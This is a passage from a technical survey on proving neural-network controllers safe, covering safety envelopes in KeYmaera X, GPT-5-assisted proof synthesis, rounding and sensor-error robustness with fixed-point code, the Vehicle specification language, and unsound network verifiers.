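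The method could be useful for checking networks because zonotopes have flat sides. The condition on the network would therefore be linear, and a standard verifier could check it without Mosaic. Hellwig and colleagues did not try this. Their model also assumes that decisions come at exact intervals, whereas the envelopes in the earlier case studies allow any interval up to T.

### Using a language model to write proofs and envelopes

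*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 for the steps that normally need an expert. To prove a given model safe, GPT-5 writes a proof script, and KeYmaera X runs it. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. To construct an envelope, the program works backwards as in the 2025 method, but GPT-5 guesses the difficult formulas. Z3 or KeYmaera X checks each guess, so a wrong guess wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

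They tested this on five problems: a train with air brakes, a chemical reactor, a nuclear plant's coolant system, a pair of oscillators and a wildlife population.

| Task | Earlier automatic tools | GPT-5 with a simpler procedure | GPT-5 with the full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the model safe | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Construct an envelope | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

For proofs, the simpler procedure gave GPT-5 the full record of failed attempts instead of a summary. For envelopes, it could not choose an earlier guess to return to or use GPT-5 to write proofs.

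Each problem had a budget of $24 for the proof and $10 for the envelope. A human expert had taken three days to prove the coolant problem, and GPT-5 found a proof in under an hour. The coolant problem also seems to be the one left without an envelope, since its runs used up the full $10 envelope budget.

These counts measure whether an envelope was correct, not how much it permits. In the wildlife problem, a forest department can release predators and prey at unpredictable times and must keep both populations above a minimum forever. The user asked for a policy that brings the populations to their equilibrium, where they stop changing. In any given state, the resulting envelope permits the department to release only one specific number of each animal. The envelope is correct, but it would be a poor test for a trained network, because a network that released slightly too many prey would violate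 it even if both populations stayed well above their minimums.

### A safe network that a strict envelope rejects

The velocity-controlled car shows how misleading a strict envelope can be. Its original envelope requires p + Tv to be positive. Suppose an engineer wants a safety margin in case the controller misses a decision, and requires instead that

`p + 2Tv > 0`

This envelope is also provably safe, since every velocity it permits would be safe for two full intervals.

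Suppose T is 0.1 seconds and the network is v = −6·max(0, p). For any positive p, the new test gives p − 1.2p = −0.2p, which is negative, so the network violates the stricter envelope in every state in front of the wall.

Yet the car never crashes, because the original envelope accepts every weight below 10 at this value of T. The stricter envelope accepts only weights below 5, so it rejects networks with a weight of at least 5 but less than 10, even though they are safe.

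The failed check does show that the network lacks the margin the engineer wanted. If the controller missed a decision at 10 metres, the car would travel 12 metres and hit the wall. But the network is safe as long as decisions arrive on time.

A violation therefore shows that the network may be dangerous, but proving that it is requires finding a crash. One way to look for a crash is to simulate the system from the counterexample, as Teuber and colleagues did for the collision-avoidance networks. If the simulation doesn't end in a crash, the network could still be dangerous, because the wind or the other driver may not have behaved in the worst possible way.

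An optimal envelope can settle the question without a simulation. It forbids an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest possible invariant. From any state outside that invariant, the environment can force a crash whatever the controller does. So if a network that picks from the sketch's actions violates such an envelope in some state, a crash is possible from that state. One still has to show that the system can reach that state.

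### The cost of a more permissive envelope

A more permissive envelope usually has a more complicated monitor, which makes the network harder to check, so the most permissive envelope available is not always the best choice.

In cruise control, the strictest useful envelope permits only full braking, so its monitor is a single equation that fixes the acceleration. Letting the car coast adds a quadratic inequality. Permitting every other safe acceleration adds another, along with three alternative conditions for ruling out a collision during the interval. Each additional inequality can double Mosaic's worst-case running time.

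Kabra and colleagues describe a general way to make envelopes more permissive by combining any two valid envelopes for the same sketch. The new invariant contains every state in either of the old ones. The combined envelope permits an action in a state if at least one of the original envelopes has that state in its invariant and permits the action there. The result is at least as good as either original, but this method has the same drawback, since the combined formula includes the inequalities of both.

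A stricter envelope can also make the check linear. Suppose the train's top speed is 40 metres per second, with A, B and T as before. The invariant

`e − p > 80v`

has no squared term. Full braking preserves it, because in each second the required distance falls by 40 metres and the train covers at most 40. The train may accelerate if its speed will stay within the limit and `e − p > 81v + 80.5`. These conditions are all linear, so a standard verifier can check them.

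At 30 metres per second, the linear invariant requires 2,400 metres of remaining distance, although the train can stop in 900. A network that accelerates with 2,450 metres left fails the linear check, even though the exact envelope would allow it to accelerate with less than half that distance.

An engineer can try the simple envelope first, because passing the check for any proved envelope guarantees safety. If the network fails, the engineer can check it against a more permissive envelope before deciding whether to retrain it.

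## Does the guarantee survive rounding, noisy sensors and imprecise actuators?

VerSAILLE's theorem assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, the sensors measure exactly and the plant carries out every command exactly. In practice, a processor rounds the results of most operations, sensors have limited accuracy, and brakes deliver slightly more or less braking than the controller commands.

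Rounding errors are usually tiny, but a proof in real arithmetic doesn't establish this. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested certificates that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a set distance of a given one. A search at the usual distances found no false certificates for three normally trained classifiers. Murray then added a large constant inside each network and subtracted it again in the last layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding a large number to a small one can lose some of the small one's digits. The altered digit classifier was still 98.3% accurate and had 9,549 certificates, at least 24 of which were false.

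Even the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks whose behaviour depends on the machine they run on, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert use it in their extension of VerSAILLE.

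### A small error near the wall

The velocity-controlled car shows why a proof must allow for errors. With T at 0.1 seconds, the network v⁺ = −9·max(0, p) is safe for all time in exact arithmetic, because the car covers at most nine tenths of the remaining distance in each interval. But if the car's actual velocity can differ from the network's output by 0.05 metres per second, the car can crash. Starting 10 metres from the wall, it can be 1 centimetre away after three intervals. The network then outputs −0.09 metres per second, but the car can move at −0.14, cover 1.4 centimetres and hit the wall. A smaller error only delays the crash, since the car keeps getting closer.

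A small change to the network solves this:

`v⁺ = 0.9 − 9·max(0, p)`

This car drives towards a point 10 centimetres from the wall and backs away if it gets closer. If it starts p metres from the wall, then after a full interval its distance is 0.1p + 0.09 metres, plus a tenth of any velocity error. It therefore tolerates velocity errors of up to 0.9 metres per second.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert describe a robot that can only stand still or move towards an obstacle. Its envelope is provably safe in exact arithmetic, because standing still is always an option. But if a command to stand still can move the robot slightly forward, it may eventually hit the obstacle, however early it brakes and whatever network controls it. Preventing this requires a vehicle that can reverse. One therefore has to check whether the envelope itself can tolerate errors before checking any network against it.

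### A game between Demon and Angel

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert treat this as a game in differential game logic, an extension of dL. Two players, Angel and Demon, share the choices in a program. A safety formula `[α]P` means that Demon can make P true whatever Angel does, so despite the names, Demon works for safety and Angel against it.

In an ordinary dL safety proof, Angel makes all the choices, including the controller's, and the system must be safe regardless. The new game gives the controller's choice to Demon, which the raised d indicates:

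`start → [(sensing error; envelopeᵈ; actuation error; plant)*] safe`

Each round has four steps:

1. Angel changes the measurement by up to a fixed bound.
2. Demon chooses an action that the envelope permits.
3. Angel changes the action by up to a fixed bound.
4. Angel lets the plant move for any time up to T, then decides whether to play another round.

The sensing error changes only what the controller reads, not where the car is.

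An envelope is robust if Demon has a strategy that always keeps the system safe. Demon has no such strategy for the robot that can't reverse. If the robot can drive forwards and backwards at up to some top speed, its envelope is robust to velocity errors of up to half that speed. At the obstacle, Demon must reverse at least as fast as the largest error, in case Angel pushes the robot forwards. If Angel pushes it backwards instead, the robot reverses at a speed of at least twice the largest error, and this must not exceed the top speed.

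When both error bounds are zero, the game reduces to checking whether the envelope permits at least one action in every reachable state. The check therefore also detects envelopes that are "safe" only because they forbid every action.

No algorithm can decide every formula of this logic, so Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove that a simpler condition is enough. For every state in the invariant and every measurement error, there must be a permitted action that the envelope would still permit in the true state after any actuation error. This condition uses only real arithmetic and covers a single round. If it holds, the original envelope could have produced each round of the game, so the original safety proof still applies.

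### The condition on the network

A robust envelope guarantees that a good action exists, but the network has to choose one. The condition on the network therefore requires its chosen action to remain permitted under every combination of errors. For the car with errors only in its velocity, the condition is

`p > 0 ∧ −δ ≤ ε ≤ δ → p + T(v⁺ + ε) > 0`

where ε is the error and δ its bound. If the sensor can also be wrong, the network receives the measured position while the rest of the formula uses the true one. The errors are simply additional variables in the query, so NCubeV can check it in the usual way. A counterexample then consists of a state and the errors that make the network's decision unsafe there.

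Errors from different sources use up the same margin. The improved car tolerates a total velocity error of 0.9 metres per second. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 5 centimetres, the network's output is lower by 9 × 0.05, or 0.45 metres per second. That leaves 0.45 metres per second for rounding and motor errors combined.

The robot with a velocity of 10p/(p + 10), which was safe in exact arithmetic, has no margin for error when it reaches the obstacle. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert lowered its velocity by 0.5 at every distance, so that it backs away when it is very close. With T at one second, KeYmaera X proved it safe for distances up to 100, with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the velocity. These bounds are nearly the largest possible, because at the obstacle, with both errors at their worst, the robot backs away at only about 0.006.

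### From an error bound to a number of bits

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert divide the work between two tools. NCubeV proves that the exact network is safe with any error up to δ, and Daisy produces an implementation whose rounding error never exceeds δ. They do this because verifying the rounded network directly is computationally very hard and, they point out, existing tools for doing so can't handle the real-valued polynomial conditions that VerSAILLE produces.

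The implementation uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. The bits before the point limit how large a number can be, and the bits after it determine the precision. With five bits after the point, a processor stores numbers in steps of 1/32 and drops any remainder smaller than that.

For the improved car, five such bits are enough. The stored distance can be wrong by up to 1/32 of a metre, and multiplying by the weight of 9 gives a velocity error of up to 0.28 metres per second. The processor stores the constant 0.9 as 28/32, which adds 0.025. The total is about 0.31, within the 0.45 available. With four bits, the velocity error from the stored distance alone could reach 0.56, which is over the limit.

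A network with thousands of weights needs a tool such as Daisy for this calculation, because errors carry over from each layer to the next. Daisy first looks for a single number of bits that works for all variables. It then tries using fewer bits for groups of variables, checking each time that the total error stays within the bound. A compiler can turn the resulting mixed-precision program into a circuit design for an FPGA, a chip with configurable wiring.

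With 32 bits throughout, the robot's program had an error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 clock cycles per decision. Because the proof allowed an error of 0.25, Daisy could reduce the program to at most 17 bits, which cut the time to 30 cycles.

Daisy was not designed for neural networks. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, which chooses the number of bits by solving an optimisation problem suited to a network's layers. On a controller with 500 hidden units, Aster finished in under 50 seconds, while Daisy needed more than 2.7 hours. But Aster can't use more than 32 bits in practice, and its estimates of how large the numbers can get are too loose for deeper networks. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert therefore chose Daisy and wrote extra code to let it process whole layers.

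### Cruise control and collision avoidance

They applied the method to four networks. Two set the acceleration in cruise control, one by picking any value in a range and the other by choosing among braking, coasting and accelerating. The other two are the collision-avoidance networks that had passed the check in exact arithmetic.

| Network | ReLU units | Error bound | Check without errors | Check with errors | Bits if all equal | Time to generate code |
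|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 256 | 1.0 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 256 | 0.01 | 1.0 min | 1.0 min | 32 | 2.0 h |
| Do not climb | 270 | 25⁻³ | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 | 1.7 h |
| Do not descend | 270 | 25⁻³ | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 1.8 h |

All four networks passed, but the first needed a new envelope. The original cruise-control envelope is not robust because it permits only full braking at the edge of its invariant. If the brakes deliver even slightly less, the car leaves the invariant. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope and proved the new version safe and robust in KeYmaera X. One way to revise it is to calculate the stopping distance for slightly weaker brakes. At 25 metres per second, reducing the assumed deceleration from 100 to 99 metres per second squared increases the stopping distance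 only from 3.13 to 3.16 metres.

When a network chooses among a few actions, an error matters only if it changes which action scores highest. If each score can be off by up to 0.01, two scores that differ by less than 0.02 can switch order. The envelope must therefore permit both actions wherever the two highest scores are that close. The collision-avoidance networks passed with their original envelope, but only for a very small error. The published bound is 25⁻³, which is 0.000064 if read literally, and a bound that small helps explain why these networks needed 42 bits.

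Mixed precision saved much less here than for the robot. It reduced the total number of bits by 2% to 6% and hardly changed the number of clock cycles. Each decision takes between 567 and 656 cycles, which would be less than 7 microseconds at 100 megahertz. A cruise controller that acts every tenth of a second doesn't need to be faster, so the main benefit of the tuning is the guaranteed error bound.

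### Errors the proof does not cover

The guarantee holds only until an error exceeds its bound. Such an error can take the system out of the invariant, where nobody has checked the network's next decision. A failed sensor or an icy road can cause errors far larger than the bounds in the table.

The bounds also leave little room for errors other than rounding. For the first cruise controller, Daisy generated code whose rounding error is guaranteed to be at most 1.0, which is the whole bound. To cover imprecise brakes too, an engineer would have to split the bound between brakes and rounding, and the program would probably need more bits. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert describe a proof with measurement errors only for the robot, so the case studies are much stronger evidence about rounding than about noisy sensors.

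An error bound can't make up for larger errors in the plant model. The cruise-control model assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the relative acceleration changes by 8, but the proof allows an error of only 1. Large variations belong in the dL model itself, where Prebet and colleagues put their highway car's varying brake force and reaction time. Many published envelopes leave such variations out because they make the safety proof harder. Engineers can use the robustness check to find out how much error those envelopes can tolerate.

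### Other work on rounding in controllers

Researchers had already studied rounding in controllers without neural networks. *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* constructs controllers for plants described by linear differential equations and accounts for the controller's finite precision.

The closest work on neural controllers is *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024), which presents a tool called Nexus. Nexus also proves safety with an error bound, then generates fixed-point code whose error stays within that bound. The proof widens the range of possible network outputs by the error bound in every control interval. But it uses reachability analysis, so it covers only a limited time, such as one second for a pendulum on a cart.

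Harikishan and colleagues tested Nexus on 12 controllers. With an error bound of 0.001, it proved seven safe and generated code for five of them. With a bound of 0.00001, it proved eight safe and generated code for seven. The controller for a car that has to climb a hill was safe only with the smaller bound. Two controllers were too difficult for the analysis, and the two largest were unsafe with either bound. Nexus took at most 66 seconds for each controller it generated code for, the largest of which had 1,820 parameters. Daisy took hours for a cruise controller with more than 12,000 parameters.

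Better estimates of rounding error could reduce the number of bits a controller needs. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, calculate how far a rounded network's outputs can be from the original's, using zonotopes to enclose the possible values in each layer. On the ACAS Xu networks, their more precise method gave error ranges 70% to 85% narrower on average than an earlier method, but only for the two smallest sets of inputs they tested. For larger sets, the earlier method was more accurate. A controller needs an error bound that holds over its whole operating range, so these gains may not apply to VerSAILLE.

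## What must be trusted, and can a machine check the joined proof?

A VerSAILLE guarantee depends on several programs and on a theorem proved by hand. A mistake in any of them could make the guarantee false and might go unnoticed, because every tool would still report success.

| Trusted part | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X's kernel and the arithmetic solver it calls | KeYmaera X accepts an envelope that allows a crash |
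| Translation of the monitor into a query | A sign changes on the way to the verifier |
| Input scaling | The query uses metres, but the network expects hundreds of metres |
| The verifier's code | NCubeV skips part of the input space |
| The verifier's arithmetic | A rounding error hides a violation |
| The theorem that joins the two results | The hand-written proof has a gap |

The kernel is a small part of KeYmaera X that must check every proof step, so a bug elsewhere in the prover can make a proof attempt fail but can't make a false proof succeed.

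NCubeV has no such kernel. It combines OVERT's approximations with PicoSAT (a SAT solver), nnenum and Z3. The theorem of Teuber and colleagues assumes that the verifier is sound. If PicoSAT misses a combination or nnenum misses a region, NCubeV never examines the corresponding states. Filter can't catch the omission, because it checks only the regions that earlier steps report.

After ModelPlex derives the monitor, someone also has to fill in the constants by hand and match each variable to an input or output of the network. The cruise-control formulas that Teuber and colleagues published show how this could go wrong. Full braking is an acceleration of −B in the envelope but +B in the monitor. This may be only a misprint, but if the actual files differed in the same way, the verifier could approve a network that speeds up when it should brake.

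Scaling can cause a similar mismatch. A network trained on distances divided by 100 needs an input of 0.5 for a gap of 50 metres. If the query uses 50 instead, the verifier analyses decisions that the network will never make on the road.

Daggitt and colleagues, whose team includes Teuber, object that VerSAILLE relies on people to join the two proofs with pen and paper, and that no machine checks whether both tools use the same specification. Prebet and colleagues had already moved part of the translation into KeYmaera X by proving that their short condition for the highway networks was equivalent to the full one, but someone still had to pass the short condition to NCubeV.

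### One specification for every tool

Daggitt and colleagues want a general-purpose theorem prover to check the joined proof. They write the safety claim in two parts:

`ψ(network) ∧ (for every function f: ψ(f) → the system controlled by f is safe)`

Here ψ is the condition on the network. A network verifier proves the first part, and the theorem prover proves the second for every function that satisfies ψ. The prover can therefore apply the second part to the network in one logical step.

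Both tools must use the same ψ, so the user writes it once in Vehicle, a small programming language for specifications. Vehicle's compiler then produces queries for Marabou, a network verifier, and definitions for one of four theorem provers. It can also turn ψ into a training objective. The specification includes any input scaling and gives the network a type, such as "takes two real numbers and returns one". The compiler rejects a specification that uses the network with the wrong number of inputs. The types don't record units, so the compiler would not detect a confusion between metres and feet.

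The theorem prover represents the network as a function without a definition and assumes that this function satisfies ψ, so it never uses the network's weights. Daggitt and colleagues chose this design because a trained network can have millions of parameters. Earlier attempts to represent networks inside provers worked poorly for large networks and supported only three kinds of operation.

Vehicle ties the assumption to a particular network by storing the verification result with a hash of the network file (a short code that changes if the file does). Two of the four provers can call Vehicle to check this record.

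| Prover | Available mathematics | Checks the stored result |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | Rational numbers only | Yes |
| Rocq | Real numbers, derivatives, exponentials | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | Most of the same mathematics as Rocq | No |
| Imandra | Real numbers, but no derivatives or exponentials yet | No |

With Isabelle/HOL or Imandra, users have to make sure themselves that they verify the network again after retraining it.

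Adding each prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in the compiler, plus a supporting library. The parts of Vehicle that handle training and verification have about 64,000 lines, none of which has to be duplicated in the provers.

One step of the translation needs particular care because Agda and Rocq distinguish between a Boolean, which a program can compute, and a proposition, which needs a proof. A test such as x ≤ 0 inside an "if" must be a Boolean, while a claim about every possible input must be a proposition because no program can try every real number. Vehicle's specification language hides this distinction from users, and its type checker determines which version each expression needs.

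### A car in a cross-wind

Daggitt and colleagues tested all four provers on a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car drives along a straight road while a changing wind pushes it sideways. The car's position p is its distance from the middle of the road, negative on the left, and the road extends 3 units to each side. In every time step, the state changes as follows:

`w⁺ = w + g`
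`p⁺ = p + v + w⁺`
`s⁺ = p⁺ + e⁺`
`v⁺ = v + c(s⁺, s)`

The wind speed w changes by g, which is at most 1 in either direction. The car's sideways velocity is v. The sensor reading s differs from the true position by an error e of at most 0.25. The network c receives the new and previous readings and changes the velocity.

The network has to satisfy this condition, where x₀ is the new reading and x₁ the previous one:

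`|x₀| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |x₁| ≤ 3.25 → |c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25`

A car that moved from x₁ to x₀ in the last step will reach 2x₀ − x₁ in the next one if its velocity doesn't change. The network's output shifts that position. The condition therefore requires the network to steer so that the car's next position, calculated from the sensor readings, is less than 1.25 units from the middle.

The proof that the car stays on the road is an induction with this invariant:

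`|p| < 3 ∧ |s − p| ≤ 0.25 ∧ |p + v + w| < 2`

The last part says that the car will be less than 2 units from the middle after the next step if the wind stays the same. A car that starts in the middle of the road with no wind, no sideways velocity and an accurate reading satisfies the invariant. Each step then preserves it:

1. The wind changes by at most 1, so the new position is less than 3 units from the middle and the car is still on the road.
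2. Both sensor readings are within 0.25 of the true positions, so they are less than 3.25 in size and the condition on the network applies.
3. The invariant's last part now concerns p⁺ + v⁺ + w⁺. Since v + w⁺ equals p⁺ − p, this sum is 2p⁺ − p + c(s⁺, s). Replacing the positions with sensor readings gives `(c(s⁺, s) + 2s⁺ − s) − 2e⁺ + e`. The bracket is less than 1.25 in size and the errors add at most 0.75, so the total is less than 2.

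Suppose the car is 1 unit right of the middle of the road with no sideways velocity, and the wind pushes it to the right at 0.5. A gust raises the wind speed to 1.5, which moves the car to 2.5. If the readings are exact, the network's output must be between −5.25 and −2.75. If the wind then held steady, an output of −4 would bring the car back to the middle in the next step, while an output of −2 would leave it at 2, where another gust could push it to the edge of the road.

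The condition on the network is linear, so Marabou can check it. Daggitt and colleagues completed the safety proof in all four provers.

Their printed files also contain a possible example of the kind of mismatch that Vehicle should prevent. The Agda and Imandra files scale a reading x to (x + 4)/8 before it reaches the network, but the Rocq file has x + 4/8. For a reading of 3, the first formula gives 0.875 and the second gives 3.5. The error may exist only in the printed version. Rocq could not detect it, though, because its proof uses only what the file assumes about the network, and the induction would succeed with either formula.

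Daggitt and colleagues prove by hand that Vehicle's translation preserves the meaning of a specification. Their proof assumes that the type checker works correctly, and it doesn't cover the final step, in which the compiler writes the result in each prover's own notation. Users of Vehicle therefore have to trust its compiler. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mismatch low because the specification language is so small.

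### A device that doses an antibiotic

The cross-wind car moves in discrete steps. Daggitt and colleagues also chose an example that changes continuously, a medical device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A neural network chooses each dose, and the drug's concentration in the blood must never exceed a safe limit. They believe their proof is the first in a general-purpose prover to show that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

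The standard model of a single dose has two differential equations:

`A′ = −kₐA`
`C′ = kₐA/V − kₑC`

A is the amount of the drug that the blood has not yet absorbed, C is the concentration in the blood and V is the blood volume. The constants kₐ and kₑ set how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. After a dose D at time zero, the solution is

`C(t) = kₐD / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))`

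The exported Rocq file uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5 and V = 10, with a limit of 30. With these values, the concentration added by a dose D peaks at about 0.0415 × D, about a quarter of a time unit after the dose. Doses are 2 time units apart.

The network must keep the current concentration plus the new dose's peak at or below the limit. For example, if the concentration is 20, the network may give a dose of up to about 240.

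The safety proof is an induction over the number of doses. The previous step shows that the concentration is safe until the device gives the next dose. After that, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so together those doses contribute no more than they did when the new dose began. The new dose contributes at most its peak. The condition on the network ensures that the sum stays within the limit at every moment, including between doses.

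The exact peak involves exponentials, so Marabou could not check the condition in that form. The specification replaces them with fractions slightly above or below the true values, which makes the condition linear. Rocq then proves that the fractions are valid bounds.

The network has five inputs (concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Daggitt and colleagues trained it with Vehicle to show that a network can satisfy the specification, and Marabou verified it. They did not test whether it treats patients well. The theorem rules out overdoses, but a network that gave almost no antibiotic would also pass verification.

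The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and 860 proof commands, and uses about 200 facts from existing libraries. The team also had to prove new facts about the derivative of a maximum, which are now part of Rocq's main analysis library.

The Rocq proof assumes that Vehicle translated the condition correctly and that Marabou's answer is right. It starts from the formula for C(t), so it does not cover the derivation of that formula from the differential equations. The proof holds for any distinct positive kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou checks the network only for specific values, which would have to match the patient's.

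The printed assumptions about the network also leave a small gap. Because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, the team treated concentrations within 1% of the limit separately. For these concentrations, the exported file assumes only that the dose is positive and below 0.001. At exactly the limit, any positive dose takes the concentration over it, so the assumptions do not imply the condition that the theorem needs. One such dose would take the concentration over the limit by at most about 0.00004, which is medically irrelevant but would prevent a strict proof.

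### What KeYmaera X still does better

Vehicle removes the pen-and-paper step but gives up much of the automation that VerSAILLE gets from KeYmaera X.

| Task | VerSAILLE with KeYmaera X | Vehicle with Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| Find the condition on the network | ModelPlex derives it from the envelope | The user finds it, and Rocq checks that it is sufficient |
| Handle differential equations | The logic has rules for them | The user starts from a solution or builds on library results |
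| Join the two results | One hand-proved theorem covers every system | The user proves it in Rocq for each system |
| Check polynomial conditions | NCubeV | Not yet possible |

Once people have worked out the envelope and the invariant, KeYmaera X can often prove the remaining arithmetic automatically. Rocq needs more guidance, but its libraries cover exponentials and logarithms, which are outside the arithmetic KeYmaera X can decide automatically.

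The lack of support for polynomial conditions is the more serious limitation for the systems VerSAILLE targets. Vehicle's language can express such conditions, but Marabou can't check them. NCubeV could, but it does not yet read VNN-LIB 2.0, the file format Vehicle would need in order to use it. Daggitt and colleagues therefore left out existing control benchmarks with nonlinear conditions, and the cruise-control condition can't be verified through Vehicle either.

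Combining the two approaches looks feasible. Other researchers have already built versions of dL in Isabelle/HOL and Rocq, and Daggitt and colleagues expect Vehicle to work with them. A user could then prove the envelope safe in dL and join the proof to the network's condition in the same prover, leaving only the translation and the verifier's answer unchecked.

### When a verifier wrongly reports "safe"

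Most verifiers are sound in theory, but the theory assumes exact arithmetic. Suppose the true minimum of a safety margin is −0.0000001. If rounding errors raise the computed lower bound to 0.0000001, the verifier reports a faulty network as safe.

Directed rounding prevents this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the computed range contains the true one. The verifier PyRAT does this on ordinary processors but can't on graphics cards, because the PyTorch library it uses there doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction.

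Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, tested five verifiers on nine networks from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark of 100 networks with known answers. Half of the benchmark's networks violate their specification. Many verifiers search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof, so Tsao and Talbot switched that search off to test the proof methods alone. Each check had a five-minute limit.

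| Verifier | Correct answers, of 9 | Wrongly reported safe |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics card | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, processor with directed rounding | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT, graphics card | 1 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 |
| JET | 2 | 0 |

Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, but the test is very small and does not rule out other bugs. The wrong answers came from α,β-CROWN's default proof method. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN answered every SAT-ReLU problem correctly, but it used competition-specific settings that combined a search for counterexamples with an optimisation solver. This search can hide a flaw in the proof method by finding the violation first. The flaw then matters only for networks whose violations are hard to find, which are the networks where a proof is most valuable.

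JET, Tsao and Talbot's own verifier, uses directed rounding on both processors and graphics cards. It gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two problems, both by finding a counterexample, so it proved none of the networks safe.

Most other benchmarks have no known answers, so mistakes are harder to detect. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition counted a "safe" verdict as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one. Even so, one entrant, SobolBox, reports networks as safe without a proof. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

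The competition also included SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers. Another entrant, ACT, tests itself by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the outputs fall within the bounds it computed. An output outside the bounds reveals a bug, but passing the test does not prove that ACT has no bugs.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can make its answer easier to trust by producing a proof that a much simpler program can check. For a ReLU network with linear constraints, the proof can list the cases for which ReLUs are on or off and show that each case leads to a contradiction.

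The one-unit network from the first section gives a short example. Its hidden unit computes h = max(0, p − 2), its output is v⁺ = −h and T is half a second. A violation would need p > 0 and p + 0.5v⁺ ≤ 0. There are two cases:

- **The unit is off.** The output is zero, so a violation would need p ≤ 0, which contradicts p > 0.
- **The unit is on.** Then p ≥ 2, and a violation would need 0.5p + 1 ≤ 0. Multiplying p ≥ 2 by 0.5 gives 0.5p ≥ 1, so 0.5p + 1 is at least 2 and can't be zero or less.

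The proof consists of the two cases and the multipliers for the inequalities. Like the witnesses for zonotopes, these multipliers are hard to find but easy to check. The checker can use exact fractions, so the check fails if a rounding error has made the proof invalid.

Imandra has a checker for such proofs from Marabou, and the checker's developers have proved it correct. Vehicle does not use it yet, so the proofs about the car and the medical device still depend on Marabou's code. A checked proof could be particularly useful in Isabelle/HOL, where Vehicle states the network's property as an assumption of a self-contained theory called a locale. If a user later imports a proof of that property for a specific network, every theorem in the locale applies to that network, and Isabelle checks the whole argument.

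NCubeV has little of this protection. OVERT moves its lines slightly away from the curves to allow for rounding, and Filter removes false counterexamples. But nnenum relies on GLPK, a linear programming library that normally uses floating-point arithmetic, and Teuber and colleagues describe no way for NCubeV to produce a checkable proof. Tsao and Talbot did not test nnenum. In the 2026 competition, it entered SAT-ReLU but not SoundnessBench, and its 58 penalties there could include false proofs.

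A checkable proof from NCubeV would have to list the cases from nnenum, show that the tiles cover the whole query, and show that every region Filter discarded contains no solution to the original polynomials.

An engineer can already take two simpler precautions. Since Mosaic can use verifiers other than nnenum, the engineer can run a second one on the same tiles. This would catch many errors in nnenum, but not errors in how NCubeV created the tiles. The engineer can also check the network with the error bounds that Teuber, Lohar and Beckert introduced for imprecise hardware. If every action remains safe when it changes by 0.01, an error of a millionth in the verifier's calculation of that action should not matter.
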